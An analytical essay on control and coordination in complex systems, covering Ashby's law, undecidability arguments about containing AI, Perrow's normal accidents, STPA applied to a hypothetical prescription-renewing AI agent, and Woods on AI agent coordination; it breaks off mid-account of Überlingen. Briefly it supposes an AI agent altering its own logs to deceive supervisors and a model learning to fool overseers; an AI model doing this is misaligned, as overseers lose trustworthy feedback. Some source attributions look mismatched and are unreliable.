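*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. This result applies to a capable AI agent, but not to a thermostat or to an overseer who only has to stop such an agent from taking a few forbidden actions.

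Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) infer from Conant and Ashby's theorem in *The CASE Framework* that people who supervise AI agents need structured models of the agents' intentions and limits instead of raw logs. That may be good advice, but the theorem doesn't establish it. A rule such as "switch the agent off if it opens the payroll database" also assigns a response to every state, and a supervisor can apply it without understanding the agent.

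### Ways to manage with fewer responses

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby thought the main difficulty in regulating large systems came from the variety of the disturbances, which tends to grow with a system's size but does not have to. He did not conclude that large systems are impossible to regulate. A regulator with too few responses has several options besides acquiring more.

A controller can regulate less, as a body does when it keeps a few essential variables, such as its temperature, within limits and lets much else vary. If the food in the cold store stays fresh at up to 3 degrees above the target, all four remaining outcomes are acceptable and three settings are enough. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) overlooks this when it applies the law of requisite variety to AI agents and says that a regulator with fewer states than its environment cannot neutralise all disturbances.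 A thermostat with two states can keep a room at a steady temperature even though the air has countless states, because most differences between those states don't affect the temperature.

A buffer can reduce the disturbances a regulator has to handle. The reference page *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a further term, K, for the disturbances a buffer absorbs before the regulator has to act. If insulation halves every temperature rise and we ignore half degrees, 12 possible rises become 6, and three suitable regulator settings leave only 2 outcomes. Restricting an AI agent's permissions works the same way. If the agent can't delete files, nobody has to respond to mistaken deletions. Telukunta and colleagues recommend such restrictions, among other controls.

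Finally, the controller can exploit patterns in the disturbances. Ashby describes a water bath that a draught may cool, sunshine may warm, or a cold object may disturb. A series of 400 such events has 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, far more than there are atoms in the universe, yet a rule with three lines, one for each kind of disturbance, deals with all of them.

The demands on a controller depend on how many different responses each step requires and how quickly the steps follow one another. The number of possible histories is a poor measure of these demands, because it grows explosively even for a water bath. This weakens a common argument about AI oversight. Telukunta and colleagues reason that oversight without technical aids "fails mathematically" because the variety of agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with the number of agents and tools while human capacity stays fixed. The required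 responses may well be too varied and too fast for a person who oversees hundreds of agents, but this depends on the agents and their tasks and doesn't follow from a theorem.

Telukunta and colleagues also propose testing whether human variety, multiplied by the gain from tools that sort, summarise and escalate the agents' actions, is at least as great as the agents' peak variety. To use this test, a company would have to quantify the agents' variety, and the result depends on which differences between actions it counts. They base the test on another inequality, H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O), where O is the oversight system and A the agents' behaviour. The right-hand side is the information that O provides about A, which cannot exceed H(O). The inequality therefore holds for any two variables, even when the overseer decides by tossing a coin.

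### Delegation and the need for coordination

A regulator can also share out the work. The British management theorist Stafford Beer built his "viable system model" of organisations on Ashby's law. As *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (2025) explains, each level of the organisation is responsible only for its own variety, and can delegate problems or escalate them. In Beer's model, as Telukunta and colleagues describe it, every working unit also contains the full regulatory structure in miniature, and an alarm channel carries the most serious problems straight to the top so that no one in between can play them down.

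If a delivery company has ten depots and each faces one of 12 possible disturbances a day, there are 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, possible combinations of disturbances. A head office with 12 responses could at best reduce these to about 5 billion outcomes. Ten depot managers who also had 12 responses each could in principle cancel every disturbance.

This calculation treats the depots as independent. If they share lorries, one manager's response may disturb another depot, so the responses have to fit together. The head office can allocate the lorries, the managers can negotiate, or everyone can follow a rule fixed in advance, as generators with matching droop settings do. Only negotiation is clearly coordination, and Ashby's law gives no reason to prefer any of the three.

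The law therefore gives at most some indirect support to the claim that control works only together with coordination. A single person can't counter all the disturbances in a large organisation, but their helpers may be machines or people who simply follow orders. Ashby considered building a machine to regulate disturbances that keep recurring. He also showed that a controller who sets the target has complete control over the outcome if a perfect regulator achieves that target. A cold-store manager who chooses among three target temperatures needs only about 1.6 bits, however many disturbances the cooling unit has to handle.

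A dictator whose officials reliably pursue the goals he sets can determine far more than he could regulate himself. Ashby's claim that, by his law, Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power" may therefore be true only of the disturbances Hitler could counter in person.

The case for coordination is stronger when the delegates are people, who have goals of their own. Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off between variety and alignment. If a delivery company gives its drivers more discretion, they can deal with more situations, but they also have more opportunities to work against the company. Strict rules make them more predictable but less able to cope with the unexpected. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which an institution has to give up some control over details to achieve its larger goals. An employer who hires experts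 for their judgement can't replace that judgement with instructions, and experts whose decisions affect one another will probably have to adjust to each other.

Ashby's law limits groups that negotiate just as much as managers who give orders, so none of this supports the claim that only coordination is possible. A committee that makes one decision a week can't counter a different disturbance every hour, however well its members work together.

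### Checking an AI system in advance

Control through a delegate works only if the delegate pursues the goal it has been given. It would be useful to check whether an AI agent will do this before it starts work, but some researchers argue from theoretical computer science that such a check is impossible.

Their argument goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice generalised this result to properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs the number 7. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

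Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). Suppose a checker could tell, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people. For any program T and input I, a programmer could write a new program that first simulates T on I, which is harmless, and then harms people. The new program causes harm if and only if T stops on I, so the checker's answer would reveal whether T stops. Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for all programs and inputs, so no such checker exists.

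The proof is valid, but it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program. A checker that may also answer "don't know" is possible, and an operator could run only the programs it declares safe. This would exclude some harmless programs but let no harmful ones through, provided the definition of harm was right.

Engineers can also write programs that are easy to check. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in seL4, the core of an operating system, meet their specification. Rice's theorem did not prevent this, because they needed a proof for only one program, which they had designed with the proof in mind. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI. They accept that no procedure can decide whether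 an arbitrary AI model is aligned, and propose building models from components with proven properties and guaranteeing that the models always halt.

For today's language models, undecidability is less of a problem than the number of possible inputs. A model does a limited amount of calculation for each word it produces, and its operator can limit the number of words, so it is certain to stop. But if it has a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs that are 1,000 pieces long, and nobody can test them all. Nobody has a complete specification of "harm" to check the model against, either. Whether a message does harm can depend on who reads it, and no analysis of the program's code will reveal who that is.

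Turing's and Rice's results become relevant again when an agent writes and runs its own programs, since these could in principle be any programs. But the operator can limit their running time and memory and cut off their network access without having to predict what each one will do. These limits reduce what the operator has to handle, just as insulation reduces the cooling unit's work.

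## What safety engineering concludes from accidents

Sociologists and safety engineers study the limits of control by asking why people lost control of systems that had accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), concluded that some technologies will eventually have a catastrophic accident however well people manage them. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find this too pessimistic. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a control problem, and researchers now apply her methods to AI.

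### Perrow's case for unavoidable accidents

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his verdict: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room lamp seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Other instruments seemed to show that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, as they had been trained to do, and about half the core melted.

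Perrow traces such accidents to two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. It has tight coupling if the links between its parts pass a disturbance on with little delay or slack. As a *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents* explains, these properties make conflicting demands on the people in charge. The whole argument runs as follows:

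1. In an interactively complex system, failures combine in ways that nobody has foreseen. The people closest to the trouble must be free to investigate and improvise, so authority should be decentralised.
2. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads before people can confer, and what one operator does changes the situation of the others. Everyone must carry out a prepared response at once, so authority should be central.
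3. An organisation cannot let its operators improvise and also hold them to a prepared response.
4. A system with both properties will therefore sometimes have a failure that its organisation cannot handle. Extra safeguards do not solve this, because they make the system more complex.
5. If such an accident would be a catastrophe, society should give up the technology.

Perrow thought that this applied to nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

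The fourth step draws on cases in which a safeguard caused the accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) mentions one at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they result from the way the system works, even if they are rare. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* objects that a system's properties cannot produce an accident by themselves, since some event has to set it off. "Unavoidable" is therefore best understood as a statement about probability. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year. Over 40 years, its chance of having one is about 0.4%, so its operator can reasonably expect never to have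 one. But if there are 400 such reactors and their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in that time is about 80%, so the public should expect one somewhere.

### Authority that moves to the expert

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers began to study organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, including US air traffic control and two aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations and rejected the third step of Perrow's argument. An aircraft carrier has a strict chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing. *Organizing for Reliability* describes organisations with different authority structures for normal, busy and emergency periods. In an emergency, the people with the relevant expertise make the decisions, whatever their rank. Because everyone has had the same training, their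 separate decisions should fit together.

Perrow answered that such efforts may make accidents rarer but cannot rule them out, because nobody can know every way a complex system might fail. His side could also cite the many near misses with American nuclear weapons that the political scientist Scott Sagan had collected. But Leveson and colleagues remark that readers can take the same near misses as evidence of luck or of good defences. Plane crashes likewise seem to support Perrow, although their long decline seems to support his critics.

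Leveson and colleagues attribute this stalemate to the way both sides classify systems. Perrow rates whole industries, and he counts nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled. Yet there has never been an accidental nuclear explosion, and commercial aviation has a very low accident rate. Mining, which ranks fairly low on his chart, has always been dangerous. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he may have inferred an industry's complexity and coupling from its accident record, in which case that record can't test his theory.

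The high-reliability researchers also misclassified their systems. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the airspace into sectors, limited what passes between them, and required enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake in time. Dulac and colleagues conclude that the good record of such systems supports Perrow's argument, and that little can be learned from it about how to run tightly coupled systems.

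Even the sailor's authority to abort a landing is a special case, because aborting puts the aircraft in a safe state and there is little other traffic at sea for it to hit. At busy airports, pilots who aborted a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Their decision was sensible, but they lacked information about the rest of the airport, and only new procedures or runways could remove the danger.

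Moving authority to the expert therefore resolves Perrow's dilemma if there is a safe state to retreat to, or if local decisions have only local effects. In other cases, engineers can often remove the dilemma by changing the design. They can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, separate the parts, or fit an interlock, a device that blocks a dangerous action. Some of these measures make a system simpler. Engineers also don't have to foresee every accident, since a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone predicting why it might sink. Tightly coupled designs remain in use largely because looser ones tend to be less efficient. Perrow's argument works much better as a warning about particular designs than as a judgment of whole technologies.

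### Where the information is

How much authority people should have also depends on what they can observe. In *Striving for safety*, Flach, Carroll and colleagues (2015) compare a nuclear power station with fast-food restaurants, and ask who can tell what state each system is in and who can change that state. They call these abilities observability and controllability, using the terms more loosely than Kalman did.

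At the Millstone nuclear power station, the staff noticed the danger first. From the 1980s, the company was under pressure to save money because of high construction costs and the prospect of deregulation. Maintenance fell behind, employees felt they had to work closer to the safety margins, and they sent the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission about 50 complaints a year. Managers could not easily tell a real warning from ordinary discontent. The commission became more active in 1996, when *Time* magazine was preparing a story, and it did not let any of the three reactors restart until the company had shown that the reactors complied with their licences.

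A new head of the nuclear programmes fired two vice-presidents and demoted a third, but regaining the employees' trust took time. When the company disciplined the manager of its oversight department, many employees saw this as an attack on independent oversight. The company also fired two contractors who had raised safety concerns, and later offered them their jobs back.

In a study of 36 restaurants, 25 used enzyme-based floor cleaners, which only work properly with cold water. But 62% of the employees who used these cleaners reported mopping with warm or hot water, probably because most people believe that hot water cleans better. The people closest to the danger could not see the pattern because a single restaurant has too few slips for anyone to connect them with the water, and it is easy to blame a clumsy colleague. The researchers found the problem by chance while studying slip-resistant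 shoes. Training helps only for a while because staff turnover is so high, so they also recommended a dispenser that supplies only cold water.

Flach and colleagues conclude that authority should match access to information. Reactor operators need the power to act and managers who listen to them. Preventing slips in restaurants requires someone who collects data from many restaurants. A head office that sees the effects of its decisions only after a long delay should make small changes and wait for the results, while people on the spot can respond quickly and strongly. The two cases were chosen for their contrast, so they can illustrate this rule but hardly test it. They do show that the high-reliability researchers' advice needs a qualification, because the person on the spot does not always know the most.

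### Drift towards the boundary

Millstone had an excellent safety record in the 1970s and 1980s, so its staff knew how to run a plant safely. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explained in 1997 how organisations lose this ability without anyone deciding to take more risk. People constantly adjust how they work, within three boundaries: bankruptcy, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy and workers save effort to avoid overload, and both move the organisation towards the accident boundary.

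People notice every day how close they are to bankruptcy or exhaustion, but it is hard to see how close they are to an accident. This is especially true in systems with several layers of protection, where skipping one check usually has no visible effect because the other layers still work. By the time something goes wrong, the system may have reached a state in which any of several small deviations would have caused a disaster.

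Rasmussen's best-known example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Different people had made decisions about the design of the ship and the harbour, the cargo, the passengers, the timetable and the running of the ship. Each decision may have made sense to those who made it, but they did not know how the decisions would combine.

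Stricter rules are only a partial remedy. According to Dulac and colleagues, studies have repeatedly found that operators modify their instructions, even in nuclear plants, and that this looks quite rational given their workload and deadlines. Some operators have prevented accidents by breaking a rule, while those at Three Mile Island made matters worse by following their training. Rasmussen wanted organisations to show people how close they were to the boundary of safe operation.

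Drift also suggests a different reading of the accidents that Perrow considered incomprehensible. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that people knew beforehand about the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but that social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. If so, Perrow overestimates how many disasters come from interactions that nobody could have understood.

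But a known risk is much easier to pick out after an accident. Dulac and colleagues report that the Shuttle programme had more than 3,000 waivers in force at any time for a little over 4,000 of its most critical components. These waivers allowed flights even though a potential problem remained. NASA therefore knew about many potential problems and had to decide which to fix first.

### Safety as a control problem

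Leveson responds to drift by treating the organisation as part of what needs control. In her accident model, STAMP, an accident happens when a system violates a safety constraint, a limit on its behaviour that must hold to avoid losses. For example, the power must never be on while the door to a high-voltage source is open, and aircraft must keep a minimum distance from each other.

STAMP represents the system as a hierarchy, which may run from the legislature through a regulator and a company's management to the operator or computer that runs the process. Each level imposes constraints on the level below and receives feedback on whether they hold. At Zeebrugge the captain lacked this feedback because the bridge had no indicator showing whether the bow doors were closed.

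Each controller, human or automatic, also needs a process model, a representation of the state of whatever it controls. Leveson and colleagues cite Conant and Ashby's theorem for this requirement, but the theorem is too weak to establish it. Accidents provide better evidence. When NASA's Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during its descent in 1999, the movement briefly triggered its touchdown sensors. The software registered a landing and switched off the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs, the software and the engines had all worked as specified. A backup computer running the same software would also have switched off the engines.

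The lander shows why Leveson distinguishes reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, whereas safety depends on how the parts work together. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while poisoning its neighbours. A system can also be safe without being reliable, since a plant that was never built would harm no one but produce nothing.

When several controllers share a process, their process models may conflict. Each may assume that another will act, or they may issue contradictory instructions, as an air traffic controller and an on-board warning system did before the 2002 Überlingen mid-air collision. Leveson and colleagues therefore want the analysis to show which controllers need to communicate.

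Leveson and colleagues use "control" in a much wider sense than Weyer and colleagues do. They count policies, procedures, shared values, an organisation's culture and the physical design of equipment as controls on behaviour. If crew members watch out for one another because they share certain values, Weyer and colleagues would call this coordination, but Leveson and colleagues could call it control. Part of the apparent conflict between safety engineers and defenders of coordination comes from this difference in vocabulary.

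Analysts can also simulate the hierarchy. In Leveson and colleagues' model of NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, attempts to speed up development caused so much rework that they shortened the schedule by less than 2%, and they made the resulting design far less safe. An early emphasis on safety improved both the schedule and the budget. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but a manager can examine those assumptions before the drift begins.

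### A hazard analysis of an AI deployment

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how to apply these ideas before an accident, using a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) summarises the method's four steps as defining the purpose of the analysis, modelling the control structure, identifying unsafe control actions and identifying loss scenarios. Suppose a clinic wants an AI agent to renew repeat prescriptions. The agent reads a patient's request and medical record, then either renews the prescription or passes the request to a pharmacist.

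The clinic first defines the purpose of the analysis by naming the losses it wants to prevent, such as serious harm to a patient. It then looks for hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss in bad circumstances. For example, a patient might have a valid prescription for a drug that is unsafe for them, or run out of a drug they need. The clinic turns each hazard into a safety constraint. For instance, the agent must not renew a drug that interacts dangerously with another one the patient takes.

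In the control structure, the clinic's managers set the rules for the pharmacist and the agent. The pharmacist can overrule the agent, and the agent sends prescriptions to the pharmacy. Feedback comes from test results, hospital letters, patients' messages and error reports. The company that supplies the AI model also belongs in the structure, because its updates can change the agent's behaviour.

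**Unsafe control actions.** *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways in which a control action can be hazardous. For the action "renew", they could look like this:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when safety requires it | The agent does not renew an epilepsy drug, and the patient runs out |
| Unsafe when given | The agent renews a blood thinner although a hospital has just prescribed an antibiotic that interacts with it |
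| Too early or too late | The agent renews a drug before the result of a kidney test has arrived |
| Continues too long or stops too soon | The agent keeps renewing a sleeping pill that the doctor meant for two weeks |

Because of the first type, the pharmacist can't make the system safe by rejecting everything.

**Loss scenarios.** The clinic then asks how each unsafe action could come about. The agent might renew the blood thinner because the hospital's letter takes two days to reach the record, leaving the agent's process model out of date. The pharmacist might miss the error because the screen shows only the drug being renewed. Every part could be working as specified. The clinic could require the agent to ask patients about new drugs, block known dangerous combinations in the pharmacy software, and show the pharmacist the full list of drugs. One clinic may see too few errors to recognise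 a pattern, so someone should collect error reports from many clinics.

None of this requires understanding how the AI model works internally. But STPA identifies risks without evaluating them, as Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) point out in *The Missing Variable*, so the clinic can't use it to find out how likely each scenario is. They also point out that the standard risk formulas, which combine scenarios, likelihoods and consequences, have no term for how well people, AI and organisation fit together. They propose adding a factor between 0 and 2, where values above 1 mean a poor fit that increases the risk. If this factor multiplies the risk, even the worst fit would at most double it, which seems far too little for a clinic whose pharmacist has stopped checking.

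### Hazards that nobody listed

The clinic's analysis is only as good as its list of hazards. Harel (2026) argues in *STPD* that no such list can be complete at design time for modern systems. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables, working conditions keep changing, AI components change their behaviour, and people and machines in different places come to interpret the same situation differently.

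The exponential growth is the weaker part of this criticism. As with Ashby's water bath, a few rules can cover a vast number of cases, and STPA works backwards from a few hazards, so nobody has to check every combination. Change is a more serious problem. If the supplier updates the AI model a month after the analysis, or a new hospital sends its letters in another format, the clinic's constraints may no longer fit.

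Harel proposes checking the system while it runs. Designers define a limited number of operating scenarios and specify which component states and actions are allowed in each. The system continuously checks that all its components are working under the same scenario and blocks commands that don't fit it. If it cannot determine which scenario applies, it switches to a safe mode that allows only cautious actions.

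One of his examples is a 2001 friendly-fire incident near Kandahar, Afghanistan. After someone changed the battery of a GPS unit, the device reset itself and replaced the target's coordinates with its own position. The device was in navigation mode while its user was directing an attack. A system that compared the device's mode with the user's task could have blocked the attack request.

Harel writes a great deal about coordination, but he mostly means consistency imposed from above, so his remedy extends control. The system's owners define the scenarios, and the software enforces them on every component. The components do not adjust the scenarios among themselves, so there is little mutual adjustment of the kind that Weyer and colleagues have in mind.

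Harel's method doesn't require designers to name every hazard, but they must describe every normal scenario well enough for the system to recognise it, and a hazard that fits a normal scenario will go unnoticed. The method also requires a safe mode, which some systems lack. The clinic's agent can hand its requests to a pharmacist, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Harel acknowledges that the additional checks add coupling and overhead, which was Perrow's complaint about safeguards, and that his theory still needs formalisation and testing. For now, run-time checks look like a sensible addition to STPA, particularly after an update, but not a replacement for it.

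### System safety applied to AI

The prescription agent is hypothetical, but AI has already been involved in accidents of this type. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses a Tesla that hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway in May 2016 while using its Autopilot driver-assistance system, killing the Tesla's driver. The company stressed that drivers had to stay attentive. US investigators found that the car's design allowed drivers to disengage for long periods, and that the system could not identify a lorry crossing its path. Dobbe recommends either making the system detect such predictable situations or restricting its use to places where its errors cannot create a hazard. Such a restriction would be a safety constraint that does not depend on the driver's attention.

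Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, makes the same criticism of the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, in which 96 experts reviewed the risks of general-purpose AI and focused on technical ways to reduce them. He argues that AI developers confuse a model's reliability with safety, which only a whole system can have, including its users and organisations, and he calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron.

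The clinic example partly supports this view. The clinic could list losses and hazards because it knew what the agent was for, and the company that trained the underlying model could not have done so for every customer. But the clinic would still prefer a model that makes fewer mistakes. Kroll and colleagues take the more defensible position that good model-level results are necessary for responsible design but do not establish safety.

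One example is a program that selected American patients for extra care. It used the cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was. Because of structural inequalities, health providers spend less on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. Its developers had been concerned about bias, but they did not see that their choice of measure hid it. The program could predict costs very accurately and still cause this harm.

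Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself, because they think it distracts from how risks arise in real systems. They seem to dismiss the idea too quickly. Unlike a valve, an AI agent with access to its own logs could alter them and so give its supervisors false feedback. An analyst can include this possibility in the control structure by asking, as a security engineer would, what the agent could do if it worked against its supervisors.

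Some machine-learning researchers doubt that ordinary engineering suits neural networks. They regard these networks as complex adaptive systems, like ecosystems or financial markets, whose parts respond to attempts to control them. A motorway built to reduce congestion may attract enough new drivers to fill it. Similarly, a model trained by overseers who make many mistakes may learn to fool them, and may get better at this as their oversight improves. Engineers usually depend on reliable parts, separate modules and redundancy, none of which prevents a system from adapting.

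This argument becomes circular if "complex" simply means "hard to control". It also tends to be about single interventions, while a controller can usually try again. For example, the city can put a toll on its new motorway. The researchers themselves recommend beginning with high-quality oversight, training models to pursue limited aims, and not building certain systems. The first two are forms of control, and the third is Perrow's conclusion.

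Leveson had already argued that reliable parts and redundancy were not enough for safety, so the argument affects her less than conventional engineers. The lack of modules is a bigger problem for her, because engineers can't divide a trained network into sectors as they did the airspace. They can still separate the network from the things it could damage, as the clinic does when its pharmacy software blocks dangerous drug combinations.

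### What accidents imply about control and coordination

Safety engineering does not support the claim that complex technical systems can only be coordinated. Leveson and colleagues describe SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that keeps submarines from flooding and operates under a strict command structure. The Navy lost no submarine to a failure of hull integrity in the programme's first 45 years. Control has therefore worked reliably in a large organisation, although Leveson and colleagues warn that few organisations have such a narrow goal and so little commercial pressure. Perrow does not support the claim either. He wanted society to abandon the systems he thought uncontrollable, and did not expect their operators to make them safe by adjusting to one another.

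Nearly everyone in the field accepts that full control, in the sense of preventing every accident, is impossible. Kroll and colleagues write that organisations can reduce risks but never "solve" them. The psychologist Gudela Grote treats partial non-controllability as a starting point for design. This is the premise that some of a technical system's behaviour will escape its operators' control. The impossibility of full control gives engineers a reason to provide lifeboats and safe modes, but it does not show that any particular safety constraint cannot be met.

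The claim that control works only together with coordination has the most support, though with conditions. A regulator could keep Millstone's reactors shut by order. But managers depended on employees to tell them what was wrong in the plant, and no order could make employees willing to do that while they expected retaliation. Controllers who share a process also have to adjust to one another, unless someone has separated their tasks in advance.

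Both conditions can be absent. An interlock works whether or not anyone trusts it, and a sensor supplies readings without anyone having to volunteer them. SUBSAFE might be a counterexample, although people may still have adjusted to one another within its strict command structure. The claim is therefore most plausible for systems in which controllers get essential information from people who could withhold it, or in which several controllers with inseparable tasks act on the same process.

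## What coordination requires and how it fails

Mutual adjustment between controllers can fail as badly as control itself. It failed in the Überlingen mid-air collision of 2002 and in the Iberian blackout of 2025, when many companies each controlled part of the same grid. Research on organisations describes fairly exactly what was missing in both cases.

### Dependencies and ways to manage them

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as managing dependencies among activities, because people whose work does not affect each other have nothing to coordinate. Some dependencies arise because one activity produces what another needs, and others because several activities need the same machine, room or budget. P2P Foundation's *Coordination Theory* mentions handling such sharing by serving whoever comes first or by setting priorities. It also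 describes a less obvious dependency called fit. For example, if one engineer designs a car's engine and another designs its body, the two parts have to fit together.

The sociologist James Thompson had already matched kinds of dependence with ways of managing them in *Organizations in Action* (1967). A delivery company has all the kinds he described. Its depots hardly affect one another directly, but they share money and a reputation, so one bad depot hurts the rest. Thompson called this pooled interdependence and thought standard rules could handle it, such as one label format for every parcel. The morning drivers can't load parcels until the night sorters have sorted them. This sequential interdependence requires a plan, such as a timetable. When a dispatcher and a driver look for a way round a flooded road, what each does next depends on what the other has just found out. This reciprocal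 interdependence needs mutual adjustment.

Rules take the least communication and mutual adjustment takes the most, so Thompson expected organisations to use mutual adjustment only where they had to. But rules work best in stable, repetitive situations. A timetable, for example, is of little use when the road is flooded.

Of these mechanisms, only mutual adjustment is coordination as Weyer and colleagues define it. Rules and plans can be imposed by a manager, which is control, or negotiated by the people concerned. Malone and Crowston's definition covers both cases. Under their definition, the claim that only coordination is possible is easier to defend, but it rules out very little, because even a dictator's five-year plan would count as coordination.

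### What partners in a joint task need

In *Coordination in Organizations* (2009), Gerardo Okhuysen and Beth Bechky reviewed the research on rules, plans, roles, routines and other coordination mechanisms. They concluded that these all work by creating the same three conditions. Accountability makes it clear who is responsible for what, predictability lets people anticipate what others will do and when, and common understanding lets them see the whole task and how their own part fits in. A timetable provides the first two quite easily. But if drivers don't know why it leaves a gap at noon, they may run an errand then and not have the lorry back for the afternoon shift.

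Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues studied a narrower case, which they call joint activity, in which people intend to work together and depend on one another to do it. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2005), they set out what it requires:

- **An agreement to work together.** Each partner commits to supporting the joint effort, sometimes at the expense of a private goal, and to warning the others before dropping out.
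- **Mutual predictability.** Each can anticipate the others' actions well enough to plan around them.
- **Mutual directability.** Each can get the others to change course when the situation changes.
- **Common ground.** The partners share the relevant knowledge and assumptions, know that they share them, and repair the gaps that keep appearing.

Common ground often fails in a way that hides the failure. For example, a dispatcher may wrongly think a driver knows that a bridge is closed. The driver has no reason to ask, and the dispatcher takes the silence as a sign that the driver knows, so neither finds the mistake until the lorry reaches the river.

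These requirements come mostly from analyzing cases, and they don't apply to everything that Weyer and colleagues call coordination. Weber's two cyclists haven't agreed to work together, and two generators that share a load through their droop settings have no assumptions. The requirements are more plausible for work that takes longer and can be disrupted.

Coordination that relies on mutual directability consists partly of small acts of control. When a dispatcher gets a driver to turn round, that is control as Weyer and colleagues define it, and in joint activity each partner can do this to the other. This kind of coordination would break down if such acts never worked, which is a difficulty for the view that only coordination is possible.

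### Woods on AI agents

Woods (2025) argues in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* that developers are giving AI agents more authority without designing them for joint activity, a course he calls "racing toward safety and systems engineering malpractice". He considers all the challenges of modern systems to be coordination problems, because these systems consist of many layers run by different people and programs. As a warning, he cites the Amazon cloud outage of 20 October 2025, when a breakdown in one layer cut off critical services for many apparently unrelated users.

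Woods revisits a danger that the mathematician Norbert Wiener described in 1950. A literal-minded machine acts correctly according to its model of the world, but it can't detect whether that model matches the world it is in. The more capable the machine, the more damage it can do before someone notices the mismatch.

His most detailed evidence is a 2025 study by Rayo and colleagues, which reanalysed 18 aviation incidents and accidents to find out how automation had helped or hindered the crews. In some cases automated systems counteracted or overruled pilots trying to rescue the situation, so the pilots could not redirect them. Crews could not always tell which system had authority over which function, and changes in the set-up could be hidden from them. One automated system might also compensate for another's faulty behaviour until the aircraft reached an unusual state that made recovery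 even harder. Pilots were still central to resolving such problems, mainly by reconfiguring the automation.

These are failures of directability, predictability and common ground, but they happened in cockpits, and flight automation can't discuss its plans as a language model can. A sample of incidents also can't show how often automation prevents trouble. When Klein, Woods and colleagues wrote about machines as team players in 2004, they thought no existing automation could fully enter into an agreement to work together. An AI agent can now state its plan, accept a correction and report a problem, but it is unclear whether it does so reliably when something unexpected happens. Better conversation alone may not make it reliable. Woods also reports research in which AI assistance helped on some problems and did harm on others, and explanations from the AI did not improve joint performance.

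He wants developers to test how well people and agents keep coordinating after a disruption, and how they resume their work. He also proposes diagrams that show what each automated agent is about to do. Both seem worthwhile even if he overstates his case. An agent that completes its own task in a quiet test may still coordinate poorly in a crisis, and measuring how AI teams perform under normal conditions would not reveal this weakness.

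### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 was carrying freight from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots on board. A Tupolev 154 was taking 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. Their routes crossed over southern Germany, in airspace that the control centre in Zurich managed.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects other aircraft from their radio signals and warns of possible collisions. If the danger persists, the two units coordinate opposite manoeuvres, and a synthetic voice tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS works independently of controllers on the ground, and in 2002 it did not send its commands to them.

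*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators (BFU), gives an almost second-by-second account of the events. At about 21:15 UTC, one of Zurich's two controllers went to rest, a habit that management had tolerated for years. Technicians working on the equipment that night switched off the main telephone system at 21:23, and the radar was running in a reduced mode without its visual collision alert. The remaining controller did not know that the alert was missing.

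At 21:29:50 the Boeing reached 36,000 feet. Twenty-one seconds later the Tupolev's crew called Zurich from the same altitude, 64 nautical miles from the Boeing. The controller did not notice the conflict. He was dealing with a late Airbus at a second workstation, on another radio frequency, and trying to call its destination airport on a faulty backup line.

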